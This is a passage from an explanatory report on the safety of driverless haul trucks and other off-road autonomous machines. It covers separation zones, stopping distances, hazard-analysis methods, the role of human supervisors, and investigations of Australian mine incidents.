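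The Department of Mines and Petroleum also set an overall standard that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a comparable crewed one, even when it loses communications. A mine must report a machine that leaves its designated area because of a malfunction, or one that starts before the "all clear" is in place. Most of the code's provisions are recommendations, and a mine may use another equally safe method.

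WorkSafe WA published its road and traffic code in August 2026. It covers all mine vehicles, and its short passage on autonomous machines refers readers to the 2015 code for details. Several of its general rules also apply to mixed traffic. One is that heavy machines and light vehicles should have separate roads where practicable, unless the extra road adds risk by creating new intersections. At the quarry, a separate road for pick-ups that crosses the haul road four times might be more dangerous than having no separate road.

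The code also requires all mobile plant to stop before service vehicles or pedestrians enter a working area where the mine cannot segregate vehicles by size. It does not specify when the machines may start again, which matters a great deal on a driverless site, where a fitter may spend three hours on the ramp.

Where vehicles do share a road, the distance between them must exceed the longest stopping distance of any vehicle under the worst conditions. For road design, WorkSafe WA calculates stopping distance as follows:

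Stopping distance (m) = V × t / 3.6 + V² / (254 × (d + 0.01g))

V is the speed in km/h, and t is the delay in seconds before the brakes are fully engaged. The friction factor d is 0.47 on a good, dry road, and g is the gradient in per cent, negative for downhill. The delay t includes the driver's reaction time in a crewed truck, and delays from position reports, radio messages and brake valves in a driverless hauler.

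With a two-second delay, the quarry's hauler at 40 km/h needs 36 metres to stop on a flat, dry road and 39 metres on a dry ramp with a 10 per cent descent. If the water cart then soaks the ramp and d falls to 0.25 (an invented figure), the hauler needs 64 metres, so a 50-metre buffer no longer protects the pick-up, even though no component has failed. WorkSafe WA lists overwatering among the risks to assess before introducing driverless machines and advises water cart operators to spray in patches, especially where vehicles brake.

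### Why a fleet needs its own hazard analysis

Even when people are kept out, driverless haulers can still endanger one another and anyone allowed inside. The SUCCESS Project Team (2020), from Mälardalen University, Volvo Construction Equipment and the firm Safety Integrity, examined this problem at Volvo's Electric Site, a research project to electrify and automate a quarry. Driverless battery haulers carry rock to a crusher there, while people operate an excavator and a wheel loader.

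Existing safety standards and processes focused on single machines and assumed that a driver would act in a critical situation. A hauler with no fault can still arrive at a busy loading zone too fast to stop for another hauler already there. Analysing each machine's hazards separately might not reveal this danger, because it depends on when and where the two meet.

The team first applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying how unsafe commands, as well as broken parts, can cause accidents. Analysts define the accidents they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each machine. For each command, they ask how it could cause harm, for example by arriving late or going to the wrong hauler. Finally, they look for the causes of these unsafe commands.

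STPA was good at finding hazards at the interfaces between systems, such as a missing or incorrect message. It was weaker on hazards that depend on how close machines are to each other or on competition for a shared resource, because the control diagram shows neither. It also handled site changes poorly, because a new route or an extra hauler meant revisiting the whole diagram, and a quarry can change from one day to the next. This gap is serious because WorkSafe WA attributes many mining incidents to changes in the traffic management system.

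The researchers therefore added other methods. In a hazard and operability study, analysts combine guide words such as "late" or "reverse" with quantities such as position or speed, and ask what would follow. For instance, if position data arrived late, a hauler would brake for where the wheel loader was two seconds earlier. In fault tree analysis, analysts work backwards from an injury or a damaged machine to the combinations of events that could cause it.

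These analyses led to traffic rules under which only one hauler may occupy the loading point at a time. The next one waits in a queue until the server releases it, then enters at no more than 20 km/h. The SUCCESS Project Team also defined four kinds of geofence: static, dynamic, periodic and conditional. A dynamic geofence can close the area around a hauler that has just broken down. Haulers keep to their geofences even if they lose contact with the server.

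The team then simulated the site in a Volvo simulator, with two haulers following assigned routes. In normal operation, the haulers neither collided nor deadlocked. In the next run, the team gave one hauler a wrong route segment. It took an unplanned path and finished late without hitting anything, but it could have hit anyone working on that path. In the last run, another wrong segment sent a hauler along a fast road towards the other one, and they collided. The hauler had collision avoidance but not enough time to brake.

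The three simulated runs show that one wrong instruction from the fleet's software can defeat the protection on a machine, but not how often such errors happen. The road where the haulers collided had a permitted capacity of three, so limiting the number of haulers would not have been enough to keep the second one out. The software would also have had to check the direction of travel.

The case for separation is more complicated when software keeps people and machines apart. A bank of earth protects people whatever the software does, but geofences and rights of way depend on software, and the same program may control every hauler on the site. If a quarry relies on its fleet management system to keep haulers away from people, that part of the system performs a safety function and needs the evidence appropriate to one.

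### Sharing a tunnel with crewed vehicles

One way to provide that evidence is to separate the safety stop from the software that manages traffic. *Arguing Operational Safety for Mixed Traffic in Underground Mining*, by Castellanos Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, presents such a design for a tunnel shared by driverless trucks and crewed vehicles. Their industrial partner, the Swedish mining company Boliden, gave the approach a preliminary review.

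Separation in the tunnel depends largely on timing. Crewed vehicles check in at their own gates and wait in buffer areas for approval. Before a crewed vehicle enters, the driverless machines must be in parking areas, at their gates or outside the tunnel. The traffic management system monitors traffic, plans routes and helps a human supervisor resolve conflicts.

People can break these rules and machines can behave unpredictably, so the design adds a safety control system that acts as a runtime monitor for the whole tunnel. It receives the position of every vehicle from sensors in the tunnel and automatically stops a driverless machine that is too close to a crewed one. Safety controllers on both kinds of vehicle send it regular heartbeat signals.

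Using STPA, the researchers focused on cases where the stop command came too late or not at all. They traced these failures to causes such as wrong vehicle positions, delayed sensor data, faulty brakes and lost communications. They derived two requirements. The command must always be available, and it must come within a set number of milliseconds of detecting the danger. They did not specify the number, but at 40 km/h, every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance.

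Castellanos Ardila and colleagues concluded that the stop function needs performance level d, because crewed vehicles enter only a few times during the operation. If they entered frequently, the required level would rise to e. Mixed traffic is meant to avoid holding up the driverless trucks whenever somebody needs to pass, and a mine that achieves this may well send more crewed vehicles through.

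The study presents a design and a safety argument for a system that the researchers had not yet tried in a working mine. They were still developing its control algorithm, and they assumed a protected communication network. The safety argument does not cover people on foot, such as the fitter at the quarry after stepping out of the pick-up, and including them would require a new analysis.

### The people who have to go in

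Even Roy Hill's dedicated zones have service vehicles such as graders and water carts working around the clock, and crewed vehicles have collided with driverless trucks inside such zones elsewhere. Breakdowns are a particular problem because the machine's condition is uncertain when somebody approaches it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists checking a failed machine as a separate risk, along with accidental switching between modes.

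The strict solution is to stop every hauler whenever a person enters the zone. If people enter the quarry's zone six times in a ten-hour day and all four haulers stop for ten minutes each time, the quarry loses an hour, or 10 per cent of its working time. This is five times the loss from needless dust stops in the earlier example. Closing only the section where the person is working wastes less time if the haulers have another way round, but a quarry with a single ramp has no such route.

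The cost of stopping haulers gives managers a reason to keep them moving at a distance from a visiting fitter. The argument that an absent person cannot be hit then no longer applies, because the fitter is in the same area as moving machines. The fitter's safety depends on the locating device, the map, the buffer and the brakes, any of which can fail.

Supporters of separation can reply that good planning removes many of the reasons to enter. Fuel bays, workshops and meal rooms can sit outside the zone, and a mine can group inspections and repairs into one daily closure. Some service vehicles can also be driverless. WorkSafe WA includes water carts and light vehicles among the machines a mine can automate. A faulty hauler that can still move can go to a transfer area for repair, but people still have to enter the zone to reach one that is bogged on the ramp.

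Emergencies allow less time for procedure, and the SUCCESS researchers point out that a rescue team entering the site is at risk unless somebody has switched off the machines. Western Australia's 2015 code therefore calls for procedures to isolate all or part of the zone and shut down the mobile equipment. Rescuers should know which controls to apply before they go in, and a member of the autonomous mining team should brief them and may need to escort them.

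Errors on the map can undo the separation without anyone noticing. The Department of Mines and Petroleum gives the example of an intersection that exists in the software but has not been built or marked on the ground. The haulers would treat it as a crossing, while a pick-up driver would see an ordinary stretch of road. Mines can reduce this risk by surveying and inspecting the ground before switching an area to autonomous operation, but this too depends on people doing the work correctly.

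### Sites that cannot be closed

A mine can usually control who enters, but the public can generally walk onto farmland, as KAN stressed in its position on driverless farm machines. Fencing every field would be expensive and might be unlawful where a public path crosses a field. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the part of the farm machinery safety standard on autonomous operating zones, sets out principles for systems that keep a machine within its boundary. It does not cover the zone itself. A tractor could therefore stay within its field as designed and still encounter a child who had climbed the gate.

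Freight yards have a different problem, because lorry drivers from many companies come and go all day. A yard can still separate people from driverless vehicles where trailers are handed over. The driver leaves a trailer in a bay and goes back behind a barrier, and the driverless vehicle can enter only once the barrier has closed. This works if the yard has room for the bays and drivers never need to return to fix a jammed coupling or fetch a forgotten document.

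Farmers can also keep people away from a machine during short jobs, for example by putting a temporary barrier around a small plot. Keeping the public out is rarely practical when a tractor works a large open field all night, so the tractor has to detect people itself, somebody has to watch it, or both.

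## The view that the supervisor is part of the protection

On the view that the supervisor is part of the protection, a fleet needs somebody who can deal with whatever the machines fail to recognise. A tractor can stop for the hazards its designers thought of, but anticipating every way a hazard can arise is practically impossible, according to Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), an account of De Koning's research. Wolf (2024), in *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery*, explains that off-road surroundings are too changeable and varied for developers to consider everything important in advance, and that people are extremely capable of adapting to unforeseen events. Burgess-Limerick, in *Human-systems integration for the effective implementation of automation*, also lists perceiving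 patterns, adapting and improvising among human strengths.

More reliable brakes do not close the gap, because something still has to trigger them. Separation closes it only for people who stay outside the zone.

Wet roads show how a supervisor can be part of the protection. Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents with autonomous haul trucks between 2010 and 2021. In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) found ten in which a truck lost traction on a wet road. Nobody had slowed the trucks enough in those ten cases, and in one of them engineers concluded from the truck's data that it had operated as designed. Like the truck, a supervisor in a control room cannot feel how slippery a ramp is, but a water cart driver can report it by radio, and the supervisor can then slow the whole fleet.

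Supporters of this view therefore count the supervisor as part of the protection only if the site designs the job so that an ordinary person can succeed at it on an ordinary night shift.

### Controllability

The performance level a machine needs depends partly on whether someone could still avoid the harm once a hazard appears. A draft of ISO 19014-1, the standard for the control systems of earth-moving machinery, calls this controllability.

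A driver in the cab can control many hazards, for example by steering into a bank when the brakes fade. Without a driver, the part of the calculation that relies on this control no longer works. For road vehicles, *Controllability and Driving Automation* describes two unattractive options. Analysts can assume that nobody can control the hazard, which leads to very strict reliability requirements, or they can use another method and no longer conform to the standard. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid responded to the same problem by extending controllability to tasks that a driver and a car share, and applied their model to three driver assistance systems.

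De Koning proposes something similar for off-road machines. She divides her broader notion of controllability, which covers the machine and the supervisor together, into five levels. They take in two judgements about the machine:

- **Machine awareness of the hazard** is how well the machine perceives the risk, from full awareness to none.
- **Degree of decision-making** is how well the machine can respond, compared with the time a person would need to react.

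The levels are meant to guide design and testing so that engineers include a person where one is needed and allow for the limits of that person's attention.

Suppose that after heavy rain the outer edge of the quarry's ramp begins to slump. The haulers' scanners look for objects on the road and cannot detect ground that is about to give way, so machine awareness is nil. A hauler's brakes work, but it has no reason to apply them, so only the supervisor can stop it. If the hauler is 300 metres from the slump, travelling downhill at 40 km/h, and needs 64 metres to stop on the wet ramp, the supervisor has about 21 seconds to notice the slump, understand the danger and press stop. That is unlikely to be enough. Johnsen and Park (2025) note in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly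 in a crisis.

Given this assessment, the engineers would need to revise the design. A 15 km/h limit after rain would give the supervisor about 69 seconds, which is better but still short. A sensor in the slope could raise an alert as soon as the ground moved. The quarry could also have the grader driver inspect the ramp after rain and report any cracks, so the supervisor could close the ramp before a hauler set out.

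However, a hauler has to brake without waiting for the supervisor if a fitter steps out 50 metres ahead of it on a flat, dry road. The scanner detects the fitter immediately, but the hauler needs 36 metres to stop, which leaves the supervisor little more than a second to act.

Remote assistance falls between these extremes. The machine detects a problem but cannot resolve it. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers' *Guidance Document Autonomy* includes machines that pass decisions about such problems to an operator.

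De Koning's scheme is still a proposal. She writes that many questions remain about how well it works in safety design and whether it needs further adaptation.

### How much credit a human response deserves

A safety case that relies on a supervisor needs an estimate of how often the supervisor will succeed. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries often make such estimates with layers of protection analysis, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues include among the methods relevant to mining automation. Analysts estimate how often a hazard gets past the normal controls, then multiply that figure by the probability of failure on demand of each further layer, meaning the share of times the layer fails when it is needed.

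Suppose the quarry's haulers meet ten hazards a year that they cannot handle, and the supervisor catches nine in ten. The supervisor's probability of failure on demand is then 0.1, which leaves 10 × 0.1 = 1 unhandled hazard a year.

When engineers take credit for a person responding to an ordinary alarm, they customarily assume that the response succeeds at most about nine times in ten. IEC 61511, the international safety standard for the process industries, allows them to claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for a control system that does not meet the standard's requirements for safety systems. The same limit applies to an alarm that reaches the operator through such a system. ISO 13849-1 gives no equivalent figure for a supervisor.

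Even a success rate of nine in ten is hard to achieve, because several steps have to go right. If the alert appears 95 per cent of the time, the supervisor responds correctly to 95 per cent of alerts, and 99 per cent of stop commands get through, all three steps succeed only 89 per cent of the time.

The layer must also be independent of whatever failed. Suppose that four of the ten hazards arise because the perception software misses an object, and that the supervisor's screen relies on the same software. In those four cases the supervisor sees an empty road and cannot help. Catching nine in ten of the other six leaves 0.6, so 4.6 hazards a year remain instead of one. Better training cannot solve this, because even a supervisor who never made a mistake would miss those four, but a separate camera feed or a radio call from someone on the ramp might. For the same reason, the quarry cannot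 count the supervisor as protection against the supervisor's own mistaken restart.

A further difficulty affects the main argument for having a supervisor. The customary credit depends on an alarm, but a hazard that the machine does not recognise may not set one off. The supervisor then has to notice the hazard unprompted, and expecting them to do so nine times in ten is probably too optimistic.

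Designers can reduce this problem with alerts for symptoms whose cause the machine cannot identify, such as slipping wheels or two sensors that disagree. At Northparkes, an Australian mine with semi-autonomous underground loaders, remote operators found it hard to tell when a loader's wheels were spinning. The designers added a slip sensor and made the wheels change colour on the screen. They did this to prevent damage to the loaders, but a similar alert could warn a supervisor about a wet ramp.

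### Designing the job as well as the machine

Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues write in *Mining automation human-systems integration*, their case study of Northparkes, that the need for people to respond to unanticipated situations is frequently underestimated. *Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, by Burgess-Limerick and Haight, is a wider review for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health that included visits to mines in six countries.

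The two researchers also contributed to the 2024 white paper on human aspects of mining automation. It predicts that automation will improve safety overall but identifies sixteen new ways it can go wrong. Some begin in the technology, such as software errors, limited sensors, lost communications and security breaches. Others involve people more directly, such as typing errors, accidental changes of mode, overwork, loss of manual skill and excessive trust in the machines. In one Western Australian incident, a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than 10 metres from an autonomous truck, which had braked. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop.

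Some accidents happen without a broken part. In December 2019, two autonomous trucks at a Western Australian mine lost communication, and two workers went to move them manually. The trucks were stationary in "exception mode", in which they are not safe to approach. When the light vehicles nearby were deactivated, the protective bubble around those vehicles disappeared from the system and the trucks returned to autonomous mode. One truck moved as a worker entered the cab. The other sounded its horn and moved forward as the second worker was about to board, and the worker stepped out of the way. The trucks' mode lights were on, but neither worker had noticed what they indicated.

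The white paper's remedy is human-systems integration, a set of engineering processes that the defence industry developed to account for human needs and limits from a project's first requirements onwards. For mining, its six areas are staffing, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health.

To staff a site, planners first analyze the tasks people will have to do, then work out how many people they need and in what roles. The plan has to include relief staff. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite Chirgwin's study of several mine control rooms, where controllers sometimes worked for six hours or more without a break, often because there was nobody to replace them. The controllers also had to write reports on matters the fleet software already recorded. Removing that task would be an easy way to give a supervisor more time to watch the haulers.

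Training also begins with task analysis. Trainers interview experts, read procedures and watch people at work to find out what information each decision requires and where errors are likely. Supervisors have to learn how the system reasons and what may happen if they override it. They should keep practising emergency procedures well after they first get them right. A simulator can expose them to events too rare to learn on the job. Varying the exercises and giving feedback less often can make trainees perform worse during the course but remember more afterwards.

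Future users test increasingly realistic prototypes of the interface, ideally in a simulator that responds to their actions. Designers measure workload and situation awareness as well as whether users complete the task. General design standards help, but they cannot resolve the trade-offs at a particular site.

At Northparkes, operators kept a list of faults and requested improvements, and the manufacturer's staff were on site to act on it. The designers also cut the number of fault alarms. On at least one occasion, an operator who was used to dismissing trivial messages had failed to react to a critical one. However, Northparkes is a single success, which is not enough to establish how many accidents this approach prevents.

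The white paper recommends that mines require each vendor to submit a human-systems integration plan with its proposal. The plan would describe people's roles, the work the vendor will do on those roles, and who will do that work and when. The quarry would then consider who relieves the supervisor at lunch as part of buying the haulers.

### Comparing ways to find hazards

If people are part of the protection, the hazard analysis has to include their decisions. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, a University of Queensland study by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, compares four methods for doing this.

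HAZID is a guided discussion of what could go wrong, based largely on the participants' experience. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) lists the ways each component can fail and ranks the consequences. The third method was STPA, which the SUCCESS team used to analyze unsafe commands at Volvo's quarry.

The fourth, Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), focuses on how people decide. Analysts list the signs a person needs to judge a situation, then consider seven kinds of response. A supervisor facing a stopped hauler might follow the procedure, reason the problem out, act on a cue, copy a colleague, press restart out of habit, guess, or put off the decision. For each response, the analysts decide whether the design should encourage, tolerate or prevent it. The quarry could not stop supervisors from forming habits, but it could disable the restart button until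 they had opened the camera view.

The researchers held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. One dealt with autonomous surface haulage, another with an automated longwall (a long coal face underground), and the third with a remotely operated coal preparation plant. Each group spent about 75 minutes on each method. Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5, with these average results:

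| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

SAfER scored highest for effectiveness, but only 0.26 of a point separates the best method from the worst, which is too little to establish a ranking in a group of at most 26 people. Participants also agreed least about SAfER, and none of the workshops completed a SAfER analysis. The researchers did not collect the post-workshop surveys from the haulage group, whose case was closest to the quarry's. The scores measure what people thought of the methods, not how many real hazards each one found or missed.

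The participants' comments are more useful. They found HAZID familiar and suited to a broad first look, but it relies on knowledge of past events and is harder to apply to a new system, which is a serious weakness for a first driverless fleet. FMECA worked better for equipment than for human interactions. Participants liked STPA's control diagram because building it together gave the team a shared picture of the system.

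Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough, and suggested testing a combination. A team would first draw a diagram of how people and machines interact. The team would then use HAZID for an existing system, or a version of FMECA based on STPA for a new one, and finish with a refined SAfER analysis of people's decisions.

### Human Readiness Levels

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with the nine Technology Readiness Levels that NASA developed for space missions. A hauler can score well on this scale while nobody has tested whether a person can supervise it. Human Readiness Levels, a US standard since 2021, cover this other half. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, set the two scales side by side:

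| Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant human abilities and behaviour identified | Basic principles observed |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines defined | Concept formulated |
| 3 | Requirements for supporting people's performance set | Concept proved by analysis and experiment |
| 4 | Design ideas modelled and tested on parts of the job | Components tested in the laboratory |
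| 5 | Prototypes evaluated in simulations of parts of the job | Components tested in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Mature design demonstrated in a realistic simulator or the actual setting | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Design tested in the working environment with representative users | Prototype demonstrated in the working environment |
| 8 | Finished design approved in real operations with representative users | Finished system qualified by tests |
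| 9 | Successful use across all intended conditions, with monitoring of human performance | Successful use in operation |

A large gap between the two scores is a warning. Johnsen and Aminoff assessed an autonomous ferry project that had reached technology level 4 to 5 but had only partly met human levels 1 and 2. The low score partly reflected poor records, because the team had done a good deal of human factors work without documenting it systematically. To meet the first two levels, the project had to describe how remote monitoring would change the operator's role, where human error might occur, and how to measure workload and situation awareness.

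The standard does not prescribe particular methods, and human factors specialists have to adapt it to each industry. At the quarry, it would be sensible to reach human level 6 before the pilot, so that the supervisor's first difficult shift takes place in a simulator.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate over autonomous weapons around 2010 and later spread to driverless cars. Johnsen and Park define it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the Norwegian safety researcher Gunhild Sætren says it requires real authority, situational awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene, and is "not just a symbolic emergency button".

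The quarry's supervisor could fail any of these tests. A supervisor who needs the production manager's permission to close the ramp lacks authority. One who is watching another hauler may lack awareness, and there may be little time to react, as with the slumping ramp. A supervisor lacks the ability to intervene if the radio link fails or if nobody has taught them which stop command covers the whole fleet.

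Johnsen and Park also help to show where the supervisor ranks among protective measures. They treat alarms, displays and workload assessment as engineering controls, and procedures and training as weaker administrative controls. Both rank below removing the hazard, so a quarry operator who can move the haul road away from an unstable edge should do that before assigning anyone to watch the edge.

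### Blame, vigilance and the law

A supervisor who lacks authority, awareness, time or ability may mainly be the person who gets blamed. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a human operator behind the wheel. As Hassall and colleagues recount, US accident investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as a cause, but also named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

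In *Reliability or Ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) note that people often get the final decision for legal or moral reasons as well as for safety. A company could therefore add a supervisor for legal reasons without making the site safer.

Supporters reply that this is a reason to design the job properly and to investigate accidents differently. Johnsen and Park recommend the "just culture" of European aviation law, which protects staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. According to Ocean Autonomy's article, an investigation should start with human error and go on to examine the design, the workload and the organisation. The article associates about 40 to 50 per cent of adverse events with weaknesses in design, procedures or technology, while Johnsen and Aminoff blame poor human factors design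 for 50 to 80 per cent of accidents. The figures vary with what investigators count as a cause, but on either estimate, punishing the operator would leave many causes in place. But a just culture does not bind prosecutors everywhere, so a supervisor may still face a personal risk that the designers do not.

In 2024, Tampere University reported De Koning's own view that relying on human intervention is impractical in autonomous machinery, because automation can leave people bored, confused or too ready to trust it. *The real danger isn't that machines will outthink us* (2025), the university's announcement of her dissertation, reports her conclusion that human oversight remains necessary for now, although people struggle to monitor complex automated systems for long periods. The two positions are compatible if the supervisor mainly responds to events rather than watching a screen continuously.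 Unrecognised hazards remain the weak point, because they may never appear on the supervisor's screen.

European Union law also limits how much a manufacturer can rely on the supervisor. The Machinery Regulation requires the control system to perform its safety functions by itself. If the hauler needs a performance level e function, the manufacturer therefore cannot fit a level d function and count on the supervisor's tenfold reduction in risk to make up the difference.

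Supporters can accept this rule because they want a supervisor in addition to the safety functions. The Regulation requires the machine to alert the supervisor to unforeseen situations that need intervention. The quarry's safety case could therefore give the supervisor some credit for closing a slumping ramp, which no safety function on the hauler covers, but none for spotting a fitter whom the scanner should have detected.

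## What accidents and operating records show

Australian mine regulators publish investigations of accidents with driverless machines, so readers can see which protection failed. The accidents happened at open-pit mines, so they are weaker evidence about warehouses, ports and farms, where the machines, speeds and people nearby are different.

### The water cart collision of 2014

In August 2014, a driverless truck was hauling waste on the night shift at a mine in Western Australia. The control room operator directed it to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. A crewed water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck would turn and realised too late to avoid a collision. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

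WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the mine had released the loop for use in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The regulator found the mine's process for planning and assigning roads inadequate.

The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. If the water cart was also doing 40 km/h, the two were closing at 22 metres a second. The stopping distance calculated earlier for a flat, dry road was 36 metres, so the two vehicles needed about 72 metres between them to stop without colliding.

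The water cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going, even though a screen in the cart displayed the truck's path. Similar screens appear in several of the 53 incident summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed. One water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, judged that there was room to pass and collided with it. Another misread a truck's position and stopped three metres from it. A third driver, in a light vehicle, was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats and stopped about four metres from a truck. A screen can warn a driver about a truck hidden behind a bank of earth, but looking at it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

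### Restarting after a communications failure

In the December 2019 near miss, two trucks moved off as workers tried to board them. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the department that then regulated Western Australia's mines, explains that a trailer providing wireless coverage had failed. The trucks were still connected, but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact. The first official summary had wrongly said that the trucks themselves had lost communication.

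Staff believed that none of the trucks could resume, so they had the vehicles in the area switched off. They did not realise that the protective bubble around those vehicles was keeping the trucks stopped.

The trucks did not detect the people about to board. The workers missed the mode lights, and DMIRS suggests that earlier communication faults may have made them less alert to the danger. The horn was the last protection, and it gave both workers time to react.

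A restart also caused the collision at Goonyella, a Queensland coal mine. Australia's Mining Monthly reported the collision in *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* (2023). Its fuller account, *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, describes how the excavator operator grounded the bucket and left the cab during a communications outage. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back. A driverless truck already in position then reversed towards the excavator, and the operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. The truck damaged the excavator but injured nobody.

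Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects. A safety representative of the Mining and Energy Union called the event a failure in safety systems and said that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. Both statements can be true, because every component may have worked while the restart procedure allowed a truck to reverse towards an excavator with nobody at its controls. The zone could not prevent this, since an excavator has to work next to the trucks it loads. It is unclear what the control room staff could see on their screens.

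This hazard remains when the truck has a driver. In February 2025, a crewed truck in New South Wales reversed into the side of an excavator's cabin. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with an excavator* (2025), the truck driver thought he had made radio contact with the excavator operator but was talking to somebody else.

In February 2019, a truck reversed into another at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine after a Wi-Fi outage. Accounts differ on which truck the outage had stopped. Leonida, in the trade magazine E&MJ, writes that it was the truck that was hit. In the press report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, it was the reversing truck. According to that report, the truck's laser scanner detected the other truck behind it when coverage returned, and it stayed still but then reversed anyway. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous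 system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that something did fail, and they seem right if the truck drove into an obstacle it had already detected. No one was at risk, but the result could have been serious if the vehicle behind had been an occupied pick-up.

In all three cases the trucks stopped safely but became dangerous when they moved again. ISO 17757 requires a machine to stay still after a remote stop until an operator intervenes. A similar rule for stops caused by lost contact, including a check that nobody is near the truck, would probably have prevented the near miss and might have prevented the Goonyella collision. But it would also give the supervisor a queue of trucks to check straight after an outage, when they are already busy.

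### The collision in the rain at Jimblebar

In March 2019, an empty driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The state's director of mines safety told ATN, a transport news outlet, that the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. The weather changed so suddenly that BHP had not slowed the fleet. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it completed its investigation.

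As in the other wet-road incidents, the trucks depended on the control room to slow them, and the control room depended on reports from the pit. The zone protected people by keeping them away, but it could not protect the trucks from each other, because separate lanes prevent collisions only while trucks stay in them.

According to Leonida, external factors caused both of the 2019 truck collisions, rather than a failure in the autonomous system. Counting rain as an external factor is generous to the system, because a safety case has to state the weather in which the trucks may run and who slows them when it changes.

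### The dozer collision at Wilpinjong

The clearest case of a supervisor missing a hazard occurred at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. On 27 May 2019, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers under the instruction of an experienced operator. The dozers pushed rock along parallel slots, and a crewed excavator worked behind them. After a meal break, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the instructor, but not which slot each dozer was in. The excavator operator thought all three dozers had moved elsewhere.

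The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how an excavator passed the end of the windrow that should have separated it from the dozers, just as one of them was reversing. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator 1.5 metres sideways into the rock face, then hit it repeatedly as it kept driving toward its programmed position. This lasted about 14 seconds, until the dozer's software detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator's operator was unhurt but needed help to get out.

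The mine had two electronic systems for keeping machines inside or outside the area. The excavator lacked one, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other. In any case, the excavator had permission to be in the area and never crossed either boundary.

The trainee had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to a third to look for a fault. A small side panel still showed two camera views from the dozer that was about to hit the excavator. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it entirely understandable that the trainee missed the danger, because people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. The excavator operator tried to radio for help, but the channel was busy, and by the time he got through the dozer had already stopped.

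Australia's Mining Monthly lists the changes the mine made after the accident. A new proximity system sounds an alarm when a dozer comes close to an excavator and stops the dozer if it gets closer. Excavator operators can stop all the dozers from their cabs, and anyone entering on foot must carry a stop device. The mine also installed an aerial camera, but most of the changes help the dozers or the people beside them act without waiting for the supervisor.

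### Pascoe's study of one mine

Individual accidents cannot show whether driverless fleets hurt fewer people than crewed ones. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) is the best public comparison. It covers one Western Australian mine from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, while the mine changed from crewed to driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine as Jimblebar. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz reviewed 1,223 records from the mine's safety database and classified the 998 that involved a haul truck by type of incident and hazard.

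Crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks had 866, about 11 per cent fewer. If the incidents were independent, the 95 per cent range for this difference runs from 21 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more, so the difference could be due to chance.

The types of incident differ far more than the totals. The published counts and rates imply about 585,000 crewed hours and 499,000 driverless hours, which give these rates:

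| Type of incident | Crewed: number | Crewed: per million hours | Driverless: number | Driverless: per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 32 | 64 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide (crewed) or lane breach (driverless) | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| Possible collision detected by the system | no such category | – | 135 | 271 |
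| All incidents, including other types | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |

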